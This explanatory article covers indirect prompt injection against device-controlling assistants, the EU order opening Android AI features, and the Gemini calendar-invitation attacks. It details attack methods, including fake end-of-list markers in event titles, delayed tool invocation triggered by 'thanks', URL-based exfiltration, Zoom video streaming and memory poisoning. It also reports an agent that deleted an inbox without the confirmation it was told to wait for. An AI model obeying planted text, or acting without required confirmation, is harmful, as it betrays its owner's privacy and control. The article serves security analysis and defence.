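# Prompt injection against assistants that can read personal data and control devices

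## How a stranger's text becomes an instruction

Prompt injection is an attack on software that contains a large language model. An attacker plants an instruction in text that the software passes to the model along with the rest of its input, and the model follows the instruction as if it came from someone entitled to give orders. The software developer Simon Willison coined the term in 2022, when most language models could do little except reply to the user in text. Google, Microsoft and Apple have since built models into *assistants*, products that answer a person's requests using that person's own data and apps. Assistants read email, calendars, notifications and sometimes the screen. Some can also send messages, open apps and operate lights, boilers and motorised windows, so an injected instruction can have effects outside the chat.

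### One question about a calendar

Suppose the owner of a phone asks, "What is on my calendar today?" The model at the centre of the assistant has no way of looking. It takes in text and images and produces text, and ordinary software around it does the rest. Google's *Function calling with the Gemini API*, a guide for developers, describes the general procedure. For the calendar question it would run like this:

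1. The developer gives the model a description of each available function: its name, its purpose and the details it needs. One function might list the events on a given date.
2. The application sends the model the owner's question together with those descriptions. The model responds with a *tool call*, a short structured request that names the function and fills in the date.
3. The application runs the function. The model never does this itself.
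4. The application sends the result, a list of events, back to the model, and the model writes a reply for the owner.

Device control works the same way. In Google's own example, a request to turn the lights down to a romantic level produces a call to a lighting function, with the brightness at 25 and the colour set to warm. The result of one call can also lead to another. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes how a central model in Gemini, Google's assistant, plans the work and hands parts of it to *agents*, components that carry out steps by calling tools. One agent handles Google Calendar, for example, and Gemini can reach Google Home, which controls household devices, the same way. Whatever enters the conversation stays in the assistant's short-term memory for the rest of the session.

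A stranger's words reach the model when the application returns the list of events. The owner typed "Dentist, 9:30", but the title of the 11:00 meeting came from somebody else's invitation, which anyone who knows the owner's email address can send. The model receives both titles in full. Its *context*, which is all the text and images before it when it produces its next output, now holds the developer's standing instructions, the function descriptions, the owner's question, the tool call and the returned events. The 11:00 title is *untrusted content*, meaning content that someone other than the owner or the developer could have written.

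The model computes its next output from the whole context. If the title is "Quarterly review", that output will be a sentence telling the owner about a meeting. If an attacker words the title as an order to open a window, the output may be a second tool call, and the attacker needs no password or access to the phone to cause it. The application has little basis for treating this call differently from the first, because in Google's format a call consists of a type, a function name and a set of arguments, with no record of whose words led to it.

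### Who attacks whom

In *indirect prompt injection*, the instruction sits in content that the assistant reads on the user's behalf, and the user is the victim. In direct prompt injection, the user is the attacker. Nassi and colleagues give the example of a customer who talks a company's chatbot into granting a discount at the company's expense.

Jailbreaking is different from prompt injection, though people often use the two terms interchangeably. A jailbreak is an attempt to get past a model's safety training, for instance to obtain a recipe for a weapon. In *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*, Willison (2024) counts an attack as prompt injection only if an application has joined untrusted text to a trusted prompt. Usage never fully settled. The US standards agency NIST put jailbreaking under direct prompt injection in its taxonomy of attacks, and Willison called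 this a misclassification in a January 2024 post.

The definition of prompt injection affects who developers think should fix it. A developer who takes it to mean "users making the model say embarrassing things" will conclude that it is the model company's problem. But even a model trained perfectly to resist jailbreaking could still open a window for the wrong person, because the calendar title involves no forbidden subject and opening windows is something the assistant is supposed to do.

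In February 2023, Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the concept and name of indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. Before Microsoft's Bing Chat launched, they had built a mock assistant on OpenAI's models and given it tools to search, fetch web addresses, read and send email, read an address book and keep notes. In one demonstration, instructions planted in an incoming email led the model to look up the owner's contacts and send them the same instructions, so the text spread like a computer worm. In another, the model saved part of the planted text in its notes. After the researchers reset the model and asked it to read its notes, it followed the planted instructions again.

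Greshake and colleagues also tested Bing Chat, which could read whatever page the user had open in Microsoft's Edge browser. Invisible text on a page could make it coax the user into giving a name and then push a link. The planted text stated only the goal, and the model generated the persuasive messages. Requests that Bing Chat blocked when a user typed them also got through when they were placed in a page, which is one reason injection and jailbreaking are hard to separate in practice. The mock assistant's tools returned prepared material, and the paper reports no success rates, so its demonstrations show that the attack was possible but not how often it would work.

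### Why there is no dependable boundary

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, a much older attack on databases. SQL is the language programs use to query a database. A poorly written program pastes whatever a visitor types into a web form directly into a query. If the visitor types a fragment of SQL, the database runs it, and the visitor can read or alter records that should be out of reach. The database treats the visitor's text as an instruction, just as the assistant treated the event title.

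Prompt injection resembles SQL injection but cannot be fixed the same way. Programmers stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, in which the program sends the database a query with a blank in it and supplies the visitor's text separately, as a value for the blank. The database engine cannot interpret that text as part of the query, whatever it contains, so no one has to guess whether it is malicious.

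A language model receives instructions and data together as a single sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words), and it only predicts what comes next. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that this makes the comparison with SQL injection dangerous, because engineers who know web security hear "injection" and assume that a complete fix exists. David C thinks there is a good chance that none ever will. Developers can train a model to prioritize some parts of its input, or put markers around the untrusted parts. Both measures make a successful attack less likely, but the underlying technology still does not distinguish data from instructions.

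Most current models receive their context in sections with *role tags*, which label each section as the developer's standing instructions, the user's words, or the output of a tool. Training is meant to teach the model to use tool output as information and never obey it. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether the tags work by examining the internal activity of four models. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read this activity, on identical passages of web text in different tags, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. Then they took text that real users had written and labelled it as tool output. Because it sounded like a user, the models still represented it internally as user text, despite the label. The probes gave "user" a probability of 76 to 88 percent on average, depending on the model, and "tool" never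 more than 20 percent.

The same measurement partly predicted whether attacks would succeed. Ye and colleagues made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to send out a private file, keeping the command constant and varying the words around it. The success rate rose from 2 percent where the command registered least as the user's to 70 percent where it registered most. They tested four models of moderate size, between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and left larger ones to future work. Still, the result gives a mechanism for something David C argues from first principles.

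Injection often fails against the best current models. In his 2026 posts on prompt injection, Willison describes a public challenge in which some 2,000 people tried to extract a secret by emailing an assistant that ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody succeeded in 6,000 attempts. In a test that Anthropic commissioned that summer, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three newer Claude models in its coding tool. Anthropic also reported in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 model had the best score yet on an outside benchmark for prompt injection.

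According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's own February 2026 tests found that Opus 4.6, the model that withstood the 6,000 emails, resisted attacks much better in some settings than in others. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6 percent by the 200th attempt, or 57.1 percent with extra safeguards. Operating a graphical interface is closer to what a phone assistant does than restricted coding is.

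An attacker's persistence matters as much as the setting. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) summarises an October 2025 study in which researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 published defences against injection and jailbreaking, adjusting their attacks as they went. They beat most of the defences more than 90 percent of the time, although the original papers for most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Repeated attempts might weaken a model's trained tendency to ignore strangers' instructions, whereas they do not weaken a parameterised query. Even if many attacks fail, a better attacker might still succeed.

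### Theft needs three things

If an assistant may at some point obey a stranger, what the stranger can do depends on the assistant's capabilities. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) identifies three that together let a stranger steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and some way of sending data out. Security researchers call the last one *exfiltration* when an attacker uses it.

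A calendar assistant handles both private data and text from strangers as soon as it reads a calendar that other people can write in. To steal the data, an attacker also needs a way to get it out, which is easy to overlook because it may not look like sending a message. Suppose the model's reply includes an image hosted on the attacker's server, and the image's web address ends with a line from the owner's email. The application requests the image to display it, and the attacker reads the line in the server's log. An ordinary link works the same way if the owner clicks it. Researchers demonstrated this general kind of theft against Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025, in an attack called EchoLeak.

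Removing any one capability in the trifecta prevents the theft, even if the model follows the planted instruction. Companies mostly remove the ability to send data out, since an assistant without private data or outside content would be of little use. OpenAI did this with Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that restricts outgoing network requests. Willison welcomed it in a June 2026 post on the trifecta because the restriction does not depend on a model's judgement. OpenAI says that injected text can still reach ChatGPT and change how it behaves.

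### Harm without theft

An older idea from computer security applies more broadly. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The operators had given the compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, permission to write to its system directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did. The operating system checked only the compiler's permission, so the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

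Hardy traced the problem to the fact that the compiler "serves two masters". It held some authority from the company and some from the user, and it could not indicate which it was using for a given file. An assistant is in much the same position, because it holds its owner's authority over mail, calendar and front door but also takes in text from people who have no such authority.

Hardy's remedy was to require anyone who asks for a file to be written to supply a *capability*, an unforgeable token that both identifies the file and grants permission to write to it. The user at Tymshare would have had no capability for the billing file. This works for a compiler because its code writes statistics and debugging output in separate operations, and a programmer can tie each one to its proper authority. A programmer can't divide a language model's output this way, because the owner's question and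 the stranger's title feed into the same computation. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, whose risk designers can reduce but not remove. Some designers build the separation outside the model, using one component to plan and another to read what strangers wrote.

Tymshare lost its billing records even though nobody stole anything and the user learned no secret. Assistants that control devices can cause the same kind of harm. An attacker who wants a window open needs the assistant to read one planted sentence and make one tool call, as happened when Nassi and colleagues used Gemini to open a window and switch on a boiler in an apartment. Blocking every outgoing image and link would not prevent this, because the action itself is the harm and no private data has to leave the home. The same is true of deleting a calendar entry.

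Willison has since acknowledged this gap in the trifecta, and he recommends a broader rule that Meta published in October 2025, the Agents Rule of Two. It lists three properties of an agent: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change state or communicate externally. Changing state includes operating windows and boilers and deleting events. An agent that needs all three properties within one session should not run without supervision, such as a person approving its actions. An assistant that reads the owner's calendar and can open the owner's windows has all three. The rule is less clear about an assistant that reads only public web pages and controls household devices. If those devices are lamps, it probably has two of the properties and may run unsupervised. If one of them is a door lock, that depends on whether the developer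 counts a lock as a sensitive system.

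## What system-level access adds, and the European order to share it

The more of a device an assistant can reach, the more of these properties it has. A chatbot installed from an app store can reach little at first. An assistant that Google has built into Android can read and operate much of the phone, and in July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to offer rival assistants the same access.

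### How a phone keeps apps apart

Android and iOS run every app in a *sandbox*, which separates it from other apps' data and functions. A recipe app cannot open a banking app's files or press its buttons. If the recipe app needs something outside its sandbox, such as the camera or the contacts list, it has to request a *permission*, and the operating system enforces the owner's answer. In a response to the Commission's draft order, Apple (2026) explained that an attacker who takes over one app therefore gains only what that app could already reach.

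Most chatbots on phones run this way. Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026), two of Google's security executives, write in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI* that ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity all run inside sandboxes on Android. An attacker who hijacks such an app with an injected instruction can use the conversation, the permissions the owner has granted and any online accounts the owner has connected. Connected accounts can be a serious exposure, because a chatbot linked to an email account fetches the mail over the internet, which the phone's sandbox does not restrict. But the sandbox normally stops the chatbot from pressing buttons in other apps, such as the owner's banking app.

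Android's accessibility services have long been a large gap in this separation. They are meant for people who can't use a touchscreen in the usual way, and they let one app read another app's screen and operate it. Apple gives the example of SharkBot, a malicious program that used these services to intercept login codes and fill in transfer forms inside genuine banking apps. SharkBot's operators first had to get their program onto the phone, whereas an assistant with similar powers is already there and an attacker only has to get it to read some text.

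### What an assistant in the operating system receives

Google gives an assistant these powers because people increasingly want a result and don't care which app produces it. In *The Intelligent OS*, McCullough (2026) told Android developers that success was shifting from getting users to open an app to completing their tasks for them. A sandboxed model can't order dinner, so Google has built channels between apps. In *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, Scott Morton (2026) describes the main channels, which Google had so far reserved for its own services.

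Some of these features supply information. AppSearch is a central store on the phone where apps can deposit data for an assistant to search all at once. Only the default assistant can use it. A long press on the home button gives Gemini the contents of the screen. Magic Cue offers information before the owner asks for it. The European Commission's web page about the order, *Alphabet specification proceedings*, gives an example in which the owner's partner messages to ask about a flight, and the phone displays the flight number it has found in the owner's email.

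Other channels let the assistant act. Through App Functions, an app can publish tasks such as "send a message" or "schedule a meeting", and the assistant calls them much as it calls the calendar function. With Computer Control, the assistant can use an app even if it publishes no tasks. It opens the app in a separate virtual window, looks at what the app displays and imitates a person using it, while the owner does something else on the real screen. In the Commission's example, the assistant reads a shopping list in one app and orders each item in the supermarket's app.

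| | Ordinary app | Assistant built into Android |
|---|---|---|
| Other apps' data | Shared collections, such as contacts or photos, if the owner permits | Search across whatever apps have put in the central store |
| Screen | Its own windows | Whatever the owner is looking at |
| Notifications | Its own; others' only with special access | Other apps' notifications, as part of the owner's context |
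| Microphone and camera | With permission, normally while in use | Live streams, for uses such as sound detection or object recognition |
| Actions in other apps | Can open another app; the owner does the rest | Calls to published functions, and simulated taps |
| System settings | Very few | Brightness, media playback, do not disturb, Bluetooth |
| Running in the background | Tight limits | Can continue with the screen off |

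The table describes Android, though Apple has also given its new Siri access to the screen and to actions inside apps.

### Why this raises the stakes

System-level access lets more planted instructions reach a model and increases the harm each can do, but it doesn't make the model any more likely to obey a given one.

An assistant that reads only a calendar is exposed to anyone who can send an invitation. Google says emails and documents can also carry injected instructions. An assistant that sees notifications and the screen is also exposed to text messages, chat groups, web pages and advertisements, and a stranger needs only a phone number to make a notification appear. Instructions can also arrive as sound. In 2017 Burger King broadcast a commercial in which an actor said "OK Google" and asked about the Whopper, and Google Home speakers in viewers' homes responded. Those speakers predated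 today's language models but had the same problem of treating a stranger's words as their owner's.

Proactive features also let the assistant act without a question from the owner. In the calendar example, nothing happened until the owner asked about the day's events, but in the flight example, an incoming message from someone else is enough to start a search of private email. The phone shows the result only to the owner, who decides whether to pass it on. The owner's privacy now depends on keeping control of that decision.

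System-level access also exposes more private data, such as login codes sent by text message and encrypted messages, which appear on the screen in readable form. Apple points out that encryption cannot protect data from a process that already has privileged access to it, and an assistant that reads the screen has such access. An attacker who hijacks the assistant doesn't have to break into the messaging app, email app and browser separately.

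An assistant that can operate other apps can also use their powers without holding their permissions itself. A video-calling app may use the camera because the owner allowed it months ago, and a banking app can move money. When Nassi and colleagues got Gemini to launch Zoom on a victim's phone, Gemini did not need Zoom's permissions. This is the same problem as the Tymshare billing file. The operating system confirms that Zoom may use the camera, but nobody checks whether the person who caused Zoom to open was entitled to do so. Apple argued that under the draft order, a successful injection would no longer stay inside the compromised app and would lead directly to actions across the phone.

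Finally, the phone may record the attacker's action as the owner's. Apps generally treat a tap as evidence of a person's decision. If an assistant imitates taps, the bank sees the right phone, the right account and a normal sequence of button presses. Apple argues that malicious commands then become indistinguishable from legitimate activity, and that the owner and the operating system both lose the chance to intervene. The virtual window makes it even harder for the owner to step in, because they may be looking at something else. The Opus 4.6 tests showed that repeated attempts are more likely to succeed against a model that operates a graphical interface, and a phone that receives hundreds of messages from strangers gives an attacker many chances to try.

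### What only the operating system can enforce

Even so, moving assistants out of the operating system wouldn't necessarily make people safer, because the operating system can impose limits on an assistant that hold even when the model has gone wrong.

Confirmations are the clearest case. In February 2026 an agent called OpenClaw deleted the email inbox of a director at Meta. She had told it to wait for her confirmation, but as Apple recounts the incident, the agent lost its original instructions and went ahead. No attacker was involved. The safeguard was a sentence in the model's context, and it stopped working when the sentence dropped out. If the operating system itself stops every deletion until the owner presses a button, neither a forgotten instruction nor a planted one can skip that step. (The owner may still press the button without reading, of course.)

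The more an assistant relies on published functions rather than simulated taps, the easier it should be to supervise. A call to a published function specifies the action and its details, so the operating system can show the owner "send this message to this person" before anything happens. A simulated tap at some point on the screen gives the operating system much less information.

The operating system can also isolate data. Apple describes running screen capture in system processes that no app can reach and excluding sensitive surfaces from capture. Android isolates its wake-word detection ("Hey Google") in a similar way. Nibeaudeau (2026), who writes the Android app for the smart-home system Home Assistant and whom Google had shut out, explains how it works in *A big win for Android interoperability*. A small model on a low-power chip listens for the wake word in an isolated process. The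 process has no network access and can't release audio until it detects a possible match, which a larger model then checks.

Home Assistant could not use that chip, so its developers ran detection inside their own app. The app needed full access to the microphone, the phone's microphone indicator was always on, and battery use rose from about 1 percent to 15 percent. Owners had to trust the developers not to misuse the audio. So withholding a system feature from a rival does not always keep the rival from sensitive data, and may push it to get that data in a less secure way.

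An operating system can also log what every assistant does at once. Android Authority found a new "Agents" page among the privacy controls in a test version of Android 17, apparently meant to let owners see what agents do in the background. A log could reduce confusion about who acted, if Android labels an agent's taps as the agent's, but it won't prevent an attack. Microsoft goes further on Windows by giving agents their own accounts.

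Apple proposed that rival assistants send their requests to a "trusted OS agent" in the operating system, which would carry out authorised requests and block harmful ones. This would limit what a hijacked assistant could do directly. But if the trusted agent is also a language model and reads the same messages, an attacker can try to hijack it instead. The proposal would also let Apple decide what its competitors' assistants may do on its operating system, which the European order is meant to stop.

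### The order of 16 July 2026

The Digital Markets Act is an EU competition law for "gatekeepers", the very large platforms through which other businesses reach their customers. Article 6(7) requires a gatekeeper to give other companies free and effective access to the operating-system features that its own services use. On 27 January 2026, the Commission opened proceedings to specify what the article requires of Google for AI services on Android devices, which about 60 percent of mobile users in Europe have. It published draft measures on 27 April and adopted its final decision on 16 July. The decision is binding, but it does not find that Google broke the law, and this type of proceeding cannot lead to a fine.

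Google must open 11 features:

- **Starting the assistant:** the long press on the home button, and always-on detection of a wake word.
- **Context:** the central store of app data; "context-aware intelligence", which covers proactive suggestions; and "ambient data", meaning live input from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers.
- **Actions:** published app functions, including those of Gmail, Calendar, Messages and other Google apps; screen automation; and control of system settings.
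- **Resources:** the AI models already on the phone, the ability to run other models there, and background running.

Eleven of the draft's 13 features survived, not 12 as the legal commentary *Keeping the Gate* (Wolters Kluwer, 2026) says. The final list omits the draft's separate headings for proactive suggestions and for integration with Google's own services, and their substance now falls largely under context-aware intelligence and app functions. *Keeping the Gate* counts the integration heading as surviving under the new name "features for access to resources", but the draft already used that name for a different group of features.

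Rivals' access must be as effective as Google's own. Google can't charge for it, make it unnecessarily cumbersome or reserve it for the default assistant. The last condition matters for security because several assistants could then hold these powers on one phone. Google must also open the features on other manufacturers' phones.

For five of the 11, Google may demand that an assistant meet privacy, security and integrity standards first. These "restricted" features are the central store of app data, context-aware intelligence, app functions, screen automation and system settings. Google or independent certifiers will assess the assistants. The timetable runs as follows:

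- **By 1 February 2027** Google publishes draft terms for certification.
- **By 1 May 2027** it publishes the final terms and starts to accept applications, each of which must receive an answer within four weeks.
- **By 1 August 2027** at the latest, Google delivers the features, in Android 18.
- **By 1 August 2028** at the latest, Android 19 lets several assistants listen for their own wake words at the same time.

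The European Commission's press release, *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), describes the safeguards as "robust". They consist mainly of certification, the owner's consent to each assistant's access, and existing EU law on data protection and product security. Google may also temporarily suspend a certified assistant if it has consistent evidence of practices that can cause users serious and immediate harm.

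### Does the order address prompt injection?

Apple complained in May that the draft did not address indirect prompt injection and left consent screens as the only protection. Apple is not neutral, since Article 6(7) binds it too. But the European Commission's own summary of the draft, *Consultation on the proposed measures for interoperability with Google Android*, doesn't mention prompt injection, and neither do the press release and web page on the final decision.

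The final measures contain two conditions that, on any sensible reading, cover prompt injection, though neither names it. According to Wolters Kluwer, a certified assistant must be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", and its developer must keep up with new AI vulnerabilities and monitor the assistant's resilience. Google has to turn these conditions into specific criteria, so the terms due in February will matter more for prompt injection than the text of the decision.

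Wolters Kluwer objects that such conditions give the Commission nothing it can test and leave Google with wide discretion over its competitors. It is hard to see how precise wording would solve this for prompt injection. A fixed test would be easy to write, but it might pass assistants that a persistent attacker could still hijack, just as the defences that researchers broke in October 2025 had passed their original tests. Kleidermacher and Liderman note that the European standard for securing AI systems, published in December 2025, does not yet deal with threats specific to agents.

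Article 6(7) lets a gatekeeper take strictly necessary and proportionate measures to protect the "integrity" of its operating system. In an earlier decision about Apple, the Commission distinguished integrity from security and privacy, and said that legislators had considered and rejected cybersecurity as a justification. An injected assistant can use access that the owner granted, through channels working as designed, without damaging the operating system. If "integrity" is read narrowly, Google might have no right to demand protection against this. The Commission appears to have taken a broader view by allowing certification for "agentic risks", and Wolters Kluwer thinks the more likely explanation is that the Commission sees AI agents as riskier than the connected devices in the Apple case.

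### Google's objections

On the day of the decision, Google said in *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans* that the decision would give outside apps powerful permissions without the vetting that phone makers now carry out. Kleidermacher and Liderman set out the detailed case in August. They say indirect prompt injection could turn an insecure agent into the main route of attack. They welcome certification in principle but see three loopholes in it.

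Their best point concerns ambient data, which is not on the restricted list. They warn that any unvetted app could get continuous, hidden access to the microphone, camera and screen. The access might not be hidden, since the Commission says that the same conditions for consent and awareness apply as for Google's own services, and Nibeaudeau expects Google to keep showing privacy indicators. But prompt injection remains a risk even when the developer is honest and the owner consents. An assistant that watches the screen sees private data and strangers' text together, and almost any Android app can send data over the internet. Those are the three elements of Willison's trifecta, and none of them requires certification. The restricted list does more to control what an assistant can do on the phone than to limit what a hijacked one could leak.

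The second loophole is that Google must, according to Kleidermacher and Liderman, let owners override certification and give even screen automation to any app they choose. The Commission doesn't mention this on its web page. If the bypass works as Kleidermacher and Liderman describe, scammers who already talk people into installing malicious apps would try to talk them through it. But without a bypass like this, people couldn't give these powers to an uncertified assistant on their own phones, even an assistant they had written themselves.

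The third objection is weaker. Kleidermacher and Liderman say that independent certifiers could admit an assistant to the restricted features without oversight by Google, and they want Google to keep authority over approval, suspension and revocation. But as Wolters Kluwer reads the measures, Google approves the certifiers, can revoke any certification and appoints the body that hears appeals. Google would lose only the final say on each application.

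Supporters of the order regard much of this as self-interest. Colville (2026) makes the charge in his title, *Google and Apple’s Anti-DMA Lobbying Strategy Goes All-in on Security and Privacy*. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, firmly rejected Google's privacy and security claims the day after the decision (Hirst, 2026, *Consumers need not fear Google’s DMA privacy claims, EU’s Ribera says*). Nibeaudeau, who stands to gain from the order, argues that the risky capabilities are already on the phone and that Google's services use them without asking for the owner's approval. In his view, the order changes only who decides which assistants get them.

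On prompt injection he is partly right. Vetting is good at catching dishonest developers, but in an injection attack the developer is honest and the instruction comes from somebody else. Nassi and colleagues hijacked Gemini, which Google built and had every opportunity to vet, so keeping rivals out would not solve the original problem. Sharing access still adds risk, however. Each additional assistant with these powers gives attackers another model to try, and the company running it may have less money to spend on defence. An owner with three assistants can be attacked through the weakest of them. Certification could reduce that risk if the terms require limits that the operating system enforces, such as confirmations that the model can't skip. It would probably reduce the risk much less if the terms mostly require developers to show that their models resist known attacks.

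Google is also challenging the order in court. On 28 September 2026 its parent company, Alphabet, and Google Ireland asked the EU's General Court in Luxembourg to annul the decision in full or in part. Digital Policy Alert lists the case as T-639/26. Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data* gives the grounds as weakened privacy safeguards and security risks for European users. Under EU law such a challenge does not suspend a decision unless the court orders a suspension, so for now Google still has to publish its draft certification terms by 1 February.

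## Calendar invitations that hijacked Gemini

In early 2025, three researchers took control of Gemini, which Google had built and vetted itself, by putting instructions in the titles of calendar invitations. Ben Nassi of Tel Aviv University, Stav Cohen of the Technion and Or Yair of the security company SafeBreach tested the publicly available versions of Gemini on the web, Gemini on phones, and Google Assistant, which by then also ran on Gemini. They attacked only their own accounts. Wired's *Hackers Hijacked Google's Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025) describes an attack in a Tel Aviv apartment that turned off the lights, raised the shutters over four windows and turned on the boiler. The researchers believe this was the first attack on a generative AI system to have physical consequences.

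Nassi, Cohen and Yair call the planted text *promptware*, meaning prompts engineered to behave like malware. On the study's website, they describe promptware as the threat and indirect prompt injection as one way to deliver it.

### An orchestrator and its agents

A central model called the *orchestrator* plans Gemini's work. In the versions that Nassi and colleagues attacked, it was a model such as Gemini 2.0 Flash or 1.5 Pro. To set up a meeting, it would have the Calendar agent find a free hour and send the invitation. Other agents handled Gmail, Drive and Google Home, and on Android a Utilities agent could open apps and web addresses.

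Google had limited what a compromised agent could do. Only the orchestrator could launch an agent, so the Calendar agent could not start the Home agent. Each agent also worked in a private context and passed only its output back to the orchestrator. If a malicious event title took over the Calendar agent, these rules should have confined the damage to the calendar.

The attackers needed only the Calendar agent's output. The agent reports events, including their titles. Even when it works correctly, it passes any text an attacker has put in a title to the orchestrator, the only component allowed to launch all the others.

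### How a delay got round the protection

The injected instruction reached the orchestrator but still couldn't open the window right away. In SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026), Yair recalls that Google's protections stopped an injected instruction from immediately activating an unrelated agent. The researchers bypassed them with *delayed tool invocation*, in which the planted instruction takes effect only after a later, ordinary reply from the user.

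Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher, had published the technique in February 2024 in *Google Gemini*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red. In November 2023, he had tested Bard, as Gemini was then called, and found that a planted instruction could make it call its tools for flights, hotels and YouTube, but not the Workspace tool, which reaches the user's email and documents. He concluded that when untrusted content entered the conversation, Google blocked sensitive tools for that *turn*, meaning one user message and its reply.

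He therefore wrote an instruction for Gemini to follow one turn later. His test email told the model that if the user made a new request, it should search the user's Drive for a document about cats and print it word for word. The user asked Gemini about the email. When the user then sent another message, Gemini called the Workspace tool and printed the document.

Google's restriction lasted one turn, but the planted text stayed in the context for the whole conversation. By the second turn, the newest item in the context was a real message from the user, so the tool call looked like a response to it. In a later post, *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, Rehberger compares the technique to phishing because the attacker has to keep the user talking, which he considers "probably not that difficult".

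Rehberger reported the problem to Google in November 2023. He considered the impact limited because Google had already closed the known way of sending data out, which used images. He warned that the impact would be high if someone found another way to send data out or if Google gave the assistant tools with write access. According to Techzine, Google took no further steps against delayed invocation after closing the image route. In February 2025, Nassi and colleagues showed Google another way to send data out and a tool that could open windows.

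### From the invitation to the open window

The window attack ran as follows:

1. The attacker sends the victim a calendar invitation. Its title imitates the markers that end a list of events, so that whatever follows seems to come from outside the calendar. The title then tells Gemini to act as the Google Home agent, to wait, and to open the window when the user gives one of four everyday replies, such as "thanks".
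2. The victim asks Gemini on their phone about upcoming events.
3. The orchestrator launches the Calendar agent, which fetches the events and returns them, including the attacker's title.
4. Gemini lists the events. Nothing happens to the window.
5. The victim replies "thanks". The orchestrator computes its next output from the whole context, which now includes a rule about what to do at this word. It launches the Home agent with a command to open the window.

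Every component followed Google's rules. The Calendar agent didn't launch anything, and the orchestrator gave the Home agent its instruction in a turn when Gemini wasn't fetching anything from the calendar. But the user had said "thanks," which isn't a request for any action. To catch the attack, Google would have had to compare the action with what the user had said.

The imitation markers probably helped. Ye and colleagues later found that models identify who is speaking partly by how the text reads, and this title was written to read like the system and then like the user. A victim might still notice such an odd title among the day's meetings.

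Nassi and colleagues describe this as a "1/2-click" attack. The victim has to ask about their calendar, which could count as one click, but many people do that several times a day. The attack is "zero-click" if that means the victim does nothing beyond using the product normally. It works only if the conversation continues, so someone who reads the list and puts the phone away is safe until their next message. The researchers made the trigger much broader for other attacks. For example, any English word of more than two letters triggered the invitation that deleted calendar events.

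The boiler and the lights worked the same way as the window. (Where the appendix should give the invitation for the lights, it prints the one for the window again, so a reader can't check that one.)

### Out of Gemini and into other apps

Some attacks use Gemini's Utilities agent to reach other apps. The agent can open a web address, and Android passes the address to whichever app handles it. These attacks start with the same sequence of invitation, question and "thanks", but the orchestrator launches the Utilities agent instead of the Home agent. They work only on Android, because they rely on the permission it gives Gemini to launch apps.

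An ordinary web address makes the phone's browser open and request a page from the attacker's server. That request alone reveals the phone's IP address, which the researchers used to work out roughly where the victim was. Their scoring scheme describes such a location as a neighbourhood or town. The server can also start a download. The researchers got a file onto the phone this way, but they don't report opening or running it.

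If Gemini opens the address of a Zoom meeting, the Zoom app launches and joins it. The attacker, already there, can then watch video from the phone's camera. In one version Wired describes, Gemini asked whether it could do anything else, and the call started when the victim said "no." Someone looking at the phone would presumably see Zoom open, but the video would already have started.

Nassi and colleagues call this movement from one program to another *on-device lateral movement*. In network security, lateral movement means using one compromised machine to reach others. A phone's sandbox should stop one app from breaking into another, but it did not help here because Gemini only opened a link, which is one of its normal functions.

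The researchers used two invitations together to steal information. One contained an instruction for Gemini to include a "source" in its answer whenever the user asked about the calendar. This source was a web address made up of the attacker's domain followed by the titles of the day's events. The other contained an instruction to open that address when the user said "thanks". The browser then requested the address, and the attacker's server recorded the request. In the test, it contained the titles of six events the researchers had made up, such as "secret meeting".

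Google had closed the image version of this leak, but opening the browser produced the same kind of request. The researchers also did this with a single email. Instructions in its subject line made Gemini put the subject of another email into a web address and open it. Only that one subject line left the phone in the test, though a longer address could carry more.

### Fourteen scenarios

Nassi and colleagues sort the attacks into five classes. *Short-term context poisoning* changes what Gemini tells the user during one conversation, and the other classes begin with it. *Long-term memory poisoning* adds content to "Saved Info", which Gemini carries over into later conversations. In *tool misuse*, the agent that fetched the malicious text misuses one of its own tools. *Automatic agent invocation* activates a different agent, and *automatic app invocation* launches other apps on the phone.

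The abstract describes all 14 scenarios as demonstrated, but the paper itself describes demonstrations of only 11:

| Class | Scenario | Basis | Risk | Risk with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | Abusive message to the user | Demonstrated | High | Low |
| | Spam | Demonstrated | Medium | Very low |
| | Phishing | Argued from the spam test | Very high | Medium |
| Long-term memory poisoning | Disinformation | Rehberger's earlier work | Low | Very low |
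| Tool misuse | Deleting or adding events | Demonstrated | Medium | Very low |
| Automatic agent invocation | Opening windows | Demonstrated | Critical | Medium |
| | Switching on the boiler | Demonstrated | High | Low |
| | Controlling the lights | Demonstrated | High | Low |
| Automatic app invocation | Downloading a file | Demonstrated | Medium | Very low |
| | Locating the user | Demonstrated | High | Low |
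| | Streaming video through Zoom | Demonstrated | Critical | Medium |
| | Leaking event titles | Demonstrated | Very high | Medium |
| | Leaking emails | Demonstrated, with one subject line | Critical | Medium |
| | Worm | Argued | Critical | Medium |

In the researchers' spam test, Gemini recommended a crowdfunding project and gave a link to it. They did not demonstrate phishing, but an attacker could just as easily supply a link to a fake login page. Nassi and colleagues argue that people might type in their passwords, because users trust Google's assistant more than they trust a text message.

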